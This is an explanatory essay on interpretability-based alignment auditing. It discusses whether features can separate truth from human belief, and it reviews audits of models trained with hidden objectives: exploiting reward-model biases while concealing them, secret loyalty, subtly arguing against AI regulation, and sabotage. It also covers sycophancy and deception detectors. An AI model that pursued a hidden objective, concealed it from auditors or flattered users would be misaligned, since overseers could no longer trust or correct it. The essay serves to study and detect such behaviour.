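One reader of Marks's proposal pointed out that some features would be suspicious whatever the truth is. If a classifier uses a feature for how smart the questioner is to decide what to answer, rather than how to phrase it, something is wrong. Finding such a feature could expose a system that gives each person the answer they are likely to accept, but not one that gives everybody the experts' consensus. The feature might also have little effect on the ambiguous set, because nearly everyone accepts the same answer to a question like what the capital of France is. The search could then rank the feature too low for anyone to read it.

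Marks's own first suggestion challenges the first step of the argument. A person could interpret a feature by its role in a circuit, meaning the features that influence it and the features it influences. Two features could be active on the same statements for different reasons. One might depend on features for the steps of a calculation, and the other on features for textbooks and experts.

Marks and colleagues had already catalogued thousands of circuits for behaviours that a program had picked out. Marks described this work as slapdash and left open whether knowing every circuit a feature belongs to would help anyone understand the feature. The truth example may be especially hard for this approach. A good way to predict what a smart person believes is to work out the truth and then adjust for common human mistakes. On easy statements there is nothing to adjust, so a classifier for truth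 and a classifier for what a smart person believes might use almost the same circuit.

Second, he suggested looking for problems in which the features are easy to read even though the outputs are hard to judge. He thought measurement tampering was the best candidate. The substitute classifier depends on the camera for every input, and a person can recognise a feature for cameras without knowing whether the diamond is in the vault.

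Finding a camera feature on the list would not show which classifier was learned, because the intended classifier may also use the camera, since an accurate camera is good evidence. Suppose the substitute classifier gets its whole score of 2 from the camera, while the intended one gets 0.5 from the camera and 1.5 from door sensors and other information. Ablating the camera features reduces the substitute's score to 0 and the intended classifier's to 1.5. The size of the drop distinguishes them, even though their outputs were identical before the ablation.

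This reply is the most convincing of the three, although it avoids the truth example instead of solving it. Marks thought that solving measurement tampering would be almost as useful as solving the general problem. He also said that if interpretability tools could not solve measurement tampering, he would worry about their usefulness elsewhere. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* encourages researchers who study model internals to try their techniques on the’problem.

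### An audit for a hidden objective

Later work has mostly studied whole chatbots with implanted faults. In 2025, Marks and others at Anthropic proposed testing auditors with a game in which one team trains a model to have a known problem and auditors try to find it. Their model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective of doing whatever it has learned reward models score highly.

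The model's developers first trained it on text that included invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford paper. The paper supposedly listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. An auditor wins by finding the single explanation for the model's odd habits.

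*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes language-model agents that later played the same game that human teams had played, using chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent won only 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fix on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may win less often on a new problem.

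Sparse autoencoder features helped the agents, but perhaps mainly by leading them to the invented documents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the earlier agents could win when the dictionary was trained on the same data as the model, but failed when its training data lacked those documents.

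When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with a dictionary trained on generic data, the dictionary did not reliably improve the win rate, whatever other tools it was combined with. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented bias in reward models, probably because that concept was rare in the generic data. An auditor could see the model's habits but had little help in finding out why it had them.

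In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. They trained 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An agent could then make up to ten guesses about a model's behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, its guesses included the right behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools, which generated many varied prompts for the model, raised this above 50%. Sparse autoencoder features gave only limited help.

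The features did provide the decisive clue in one case. Some of the models had learned to argue subtly against regulating AI, and the chat-only agent never discovered this in the versions trained most strongly against confessing. Another agent was given a list of the features most active across 50 generic prompts, which included "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks". It guessed the behaviour and confirmed it with further questions. This fits Marks's second suggestion, since a feature about regulation is easy to recognise.

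### Explanations written in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the fixed list of features with free text. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation h and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The second sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

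loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the vector that the second model produces from the text. This plays the same role as the reconstruction term for a sparse autoencoder, except that the vector is produced from a few paragraphs instead of a list of feature strengths.

This loss does not require the explanation to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by another language model. After further training to reduce the loss, the explanations for the three Claude models they studied accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French worsened the reconstruction only slightly, so the two models were probably not using a hidden code.

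Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents using this tool without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time in the hidden-objective audit. Agents without the tool won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. If ten independent runs each had a 12–15% chance of winning, at least one would win 72–80% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise the right report among the ten.

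The comparison may have favoured the new tool because the researchers had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, although the change was reasonable. The tool did not help agents that could search only the early training data, where the invented documents were easy to find. An autoencoder trained at a later layer revealed particular habits but not their connection to reward models.

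The explanations also may not come entirely from the activations. The autoencoder's own training text did not include the invented documents, but both of its halves began as copies of the model under audit, which had already learned from them. An explanation that mentions the Oxford paper could therefore come partly from what the half that writes explanations had already learned. This may not matter to an auditor if the clue is correct, but someone checking what a classifier uses needs to know whether the clue came from the activation.

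Explanations can also contain invented details. For example, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from an input that did not contain it. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, general claims about the input were right about 64% of the time, but specific quotations and numbers only 24%. Claims that recur across several tokens are more reliable. A person can catch false claims about the input by reading it, but cannot check claims about the model's internal processing this way. Anthropic advises looking for themes and confirming them by other methods.

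One way to confirm an explanation is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. The model almost always answered with an even number and did not mention the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, turned both versions into vectors, and added a scaled version of the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

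Testing a classifier built from a probe would require this kind of edit. An explanation of the activations can show that gender is present but not which probe uses it, because the gender-only and profession-only probes take exactly the same activations as input. If editing the explanation from "a woman" to "a man" changes the rebuilt activation by Δ, the score of a linear probe with weights w changes by w·Δ. A large change would indicate that the probe uses gender, as long as the edit does not also change the profession.

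### Why the audits do not test the objection

The chatbots in these audits behaved unusually in ordinary conversation, so they were not behaviourally identical to good ones. Their hidden objectives were also recognisable once described. Anyone can see without special knowledge that a chatbot should not add chocolate to every recipe because it learned from text that reward models score chocolate highly. The difficulty was finding the concept, whereas Marks's objection applies when the reader has found both concepts and cannot tell them apart.

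In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), auditors had to separate bad models from good ones, a task closer in form to Marks's problem. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. But the developers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did, so the auditors could rely on behaviour.

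A natural language explanation might face the same objection as a feature. If it reads "this statement is correct", a reader cannot tell whether that refers to the truth or to what people believe. Training the two models that write and decode the text somewhat encourages different words for different activations. However, a small distinction can be lost in the 20–40% of the variance that the text does not capture, and on easy statements there may be little difference to describe.

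Researchers could test the objection with readers who know less than they do. For instance, people without medical training could try to tell features for "true" from features for "true according to the public" on medical statements, and doctors could score their choices. If the readers kept choosing the feature for public belief, this would support Marks's argument.

### Sycophancy and deception

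In 2025, critics of the biography experiment suggested two more relevant tests. One was to use SHIFT to improve a probe that detects deception. The other was to remove unwanted features from a reward model so it rewards correct answers instead of sycophantic ones, which agree with or flatter the user. The closest studies from 2026 address other questions.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) tracks features for sycophancy while a chatbot reasons. It uses the 50 features whose labels best matched a Neuronpedia search for "sycophantic". This may be a sensible way to study how sycophancy develops, but it assumes the labels are accurate, and they may be wrong exactly where people cannot tell a correct answer from a pleasing one.

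*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares features on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning. Its labels come from the reward, as the paper acknowledges, so they cannot show whether a feature tracks good reasoning or something else that earns reward. The title suggests one possibility, which is whether the solution is complete. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses sparse autoencoders to detect and reduce unstable preferences, but a preference for an unintended quality, such as flattery, could also be stable.

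*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* examines a model that Anthropic and its collaborators released for auditing games, and finds features that differ between concealing and confessing answers. Part of the difference comes from linguistic patterns that existed before the model's special training. A deception detector built on these features might therefore respond to evasive wording and miss a fluent lie.

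Tools that read a model's activations may add little when other evidence is available. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), agents predicted how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and those with such tools did no better than those that only read the transcript. This does not settle Marks's problem, where the outputs are assumed to be no help, but it removes one reason to trust the tools there.

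Even a correct reading of the features might not persuade anyone else. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from inside a model must rest at least partly on behaviour to be convincing. Malign-looking internal reasoning could count as evidence if it also predicted the model's behaviour. In the vault, developers could get behavioural evidence by tampering with a camera themselves and checking which classifier still reports a diamond. They have no similar test for statements whose truth nobody can establish.
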